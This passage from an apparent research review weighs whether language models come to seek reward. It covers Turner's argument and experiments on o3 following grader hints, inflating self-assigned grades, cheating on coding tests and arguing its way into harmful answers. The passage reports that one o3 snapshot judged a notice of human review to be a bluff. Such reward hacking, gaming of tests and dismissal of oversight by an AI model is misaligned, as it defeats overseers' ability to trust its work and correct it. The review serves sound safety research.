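In December 2025, before these 2026 studies of o3 appeared, Turner answered readers who thought that cheating by language models had refuted *Reward is not the optimization target*. The essay was about agents that pursue the reward signal for its own sake, such as by overwriting the code that computes it. A model that writes the expected test answers straight into its program has only found an unintended way to score well. According to Turner, nearly all the cheating observed so far was of this second kind. As evidence, Turner cited an Anthropic experiment designed to lead Claude step by step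 towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

Turner also argued that a model's written reasoning can't establish whether it values reward in itself. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what people write about AI, seeking reward as a step towards some other goal, or valuing reward in itself.

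But Turner withdrew one argument from 2022. It held that reward-seeking would have to arise early in training, when a system doesn't yet know what reward is. Language models know this before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. Turner now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than in 2022, though still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. To refute this prediction, a system would have to meet three conditions:

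- Given a clear choice, it takes reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward, more than 70% of the time and in varied settings.
- It learned this from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that encouraged it.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it.

The belief-changing method answers Turner's point about written reasoning, because it doesn't depend on what a model writes. Loose language can't explain why two copies of o3 differed by 78 points on the same task. o3 may have picked up its interest in graders from human writing about AI, but its actions would still depend on its beliefs about the grader. The method can't distinguish between the last two of Turner's four readings, because either motive would make the model follow its grader.

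The main experiments also don't meet Turner's first condition, because the model didn't have to give up the task to get the reward. Code with the grader's preferred quotation marks still completes the task, and breaking the promise was the only way to finish the task.

A simpler test comes closer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give an example in which a user asks a late o3 snapshot for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model answered 4. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a follow-up to the metagaming work, studies a similar conflict systematically by changing one part of the prompt at a time:

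- **The name of the field.** The late snapshot did not follow the hint when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss". Over training, the model increasingly followed it when the name was "score" or "grade".
- **Warnings.** The late snapshot still sometimes followed the hint after reading that this would be misaligned and that the developers did not want it.
- **Oversight.** A notice that a person would review its reasoning did not stop it completely. In some cases it decided that the threat was a bluff.

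The late snapshot followed the hint more often than either the early snapshot or the released o3. Because the field's name affected the result, the model is unlikely to be following just any odd remark in its prompt. Still, this is one artificial setting, and a model that answers 4 is not tampering with anything, so Turner's third condition is still not met. A co-author of the post adds that nobody can tell from such behaviour whether the model wants reward for its own sake.

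Turner's prediction therefore still holds, but it covers a narrower kind of system than the broad conclusion does. A model that keeps its promises only when it thinks the grader rewards honesty is a problem for its developers even if it would never overwrite its reward function.

### Five differences at once

The rise in o3 counts against the claim that more optimization never produces reward-seeking. The early and late snapshots came from the same pretrained model and differed mainly in how much reinforcement learning they had received. But this comparison can't explain why o3 changed and the game-playing agents apparently did not, because o3 and those agents differ in at least five ways.

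| | Game-playing agents | Language models such as o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier training | None, or recorded human games | A huge amount of human text |
| Knowledge of their own training | None | They can describe graders and sometimes recognize tests |
| Environments | One game | Many kinds of task |
| Match between reward and task | Exact or close | Often imperfect |
| Access to the scoring | None | Sometimes |

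If each of the five differences is either present or absent, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. The game-playing agents roughly match the combination with none of them, and o3 matches the one with all five. With only these two cases, the cause could be any one of the differences or any group of them.

Some of the five factors may matter only in combination. A faulty grader gives a model a reason to think about graders, but the model can do so only if it already has the concept of a grader. The factors also tend to occur together, since a model learns about its training largely from human text, and access to the scoring is one of the things that can make a reward fail to match the task. The table leaves out that language models also have much larger networks and write out their reasoning.

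Another weakness of the comparison is that nobody has tested the three game-playing agents for reward-seeking, so the difference that the five factors are supposed to explain is partly an assumption.

### Changing one factor at a time

Experiments that change a single factor avoid this problem. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) changed only the model's access to its own scoring. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarize news articles. In the first condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1, and that grade was its reward. In the second, the model still graded itself, but its reward was the answer's true score, regardless of the grade. In the third, the model received the true score and did not grade itself.

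A model that always grades itself 1 gets a reward of 1 at every step, while an honest model gets at most some amount r below 1, because its answers aren't perfect. Inflating one grade doesn't stop the model from inflating later ones, so always inflating gets at least 1 − r more reward at each step, however much future reward counts.

When Llama set its own reward on summaries, that reward climbed to about 0.95, while its true score was about 0.05. With external scoring and no self-grading, its true score was about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. Inflation on summaries was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it was not, so the models were overconfident even without control over the reward, and that control added about 0.37. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation was only about 0.20 even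 when the grade was the reward.

When a model's own grade is the reward, writing a better summary doesn't increase the reward, so training doesn't push the model to improve its summaries. This makes the low true score less surprising. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. As with the score field in the vulnerability games, the experiment shows that an exposed reward channel is enough to produce reward hacking, but it doesn't test whether the models came to care about reward.

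In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught copies of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open OpenAI model, to follow a written constitution with rules such as being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then gave these copies and the original model the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded breaking the rules.

In one experiment, training rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests and the copies to 60%. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal. A copy whose constitution had no rule against harm learned almost as slowly, so the rule did not cause the delay.

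In the other, the models trained on coding tasks that they could cheat on. On a benchmark whose tests contradict the task, the original's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the copies learned to cheat as well. But on simple written tasks unlike those in training, the copies still cheated less than the original.

The clearest lasting difference was in how the models reasoned. The copies preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original. In one case, which gave Khursheed and colleagues' paper its title, a model dismissed a home-made knife as a small weapon. Good character training delayed one kind of misbehaviour and limited how far another spread, but it did not offset a reward that kept reinforcing both.

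Results from one family of models may also not hold for another. *Investigating reward hacking*, a progress report from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. EleutherAI found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. When it instead trained models directly on examples of cheating, OpenAI's open models carried the cheating over to new coding problems much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did. Differences between model families could also be part of the reason that Olmo 3 did not behave like o3.

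These experiments do not test two of the five differences, the number of environments and pretraining. Varying the number of environments while keeping the total amount of training the same would test the toy model's prediction that variety favours reward-seeking. For pretraining, Turner suggests that if anyone produces a reward optimizer, they could repeat the training on a model that has never read about reinforcement learning or misbehaving AI. This would help show whether the first model had merely absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs want reward.
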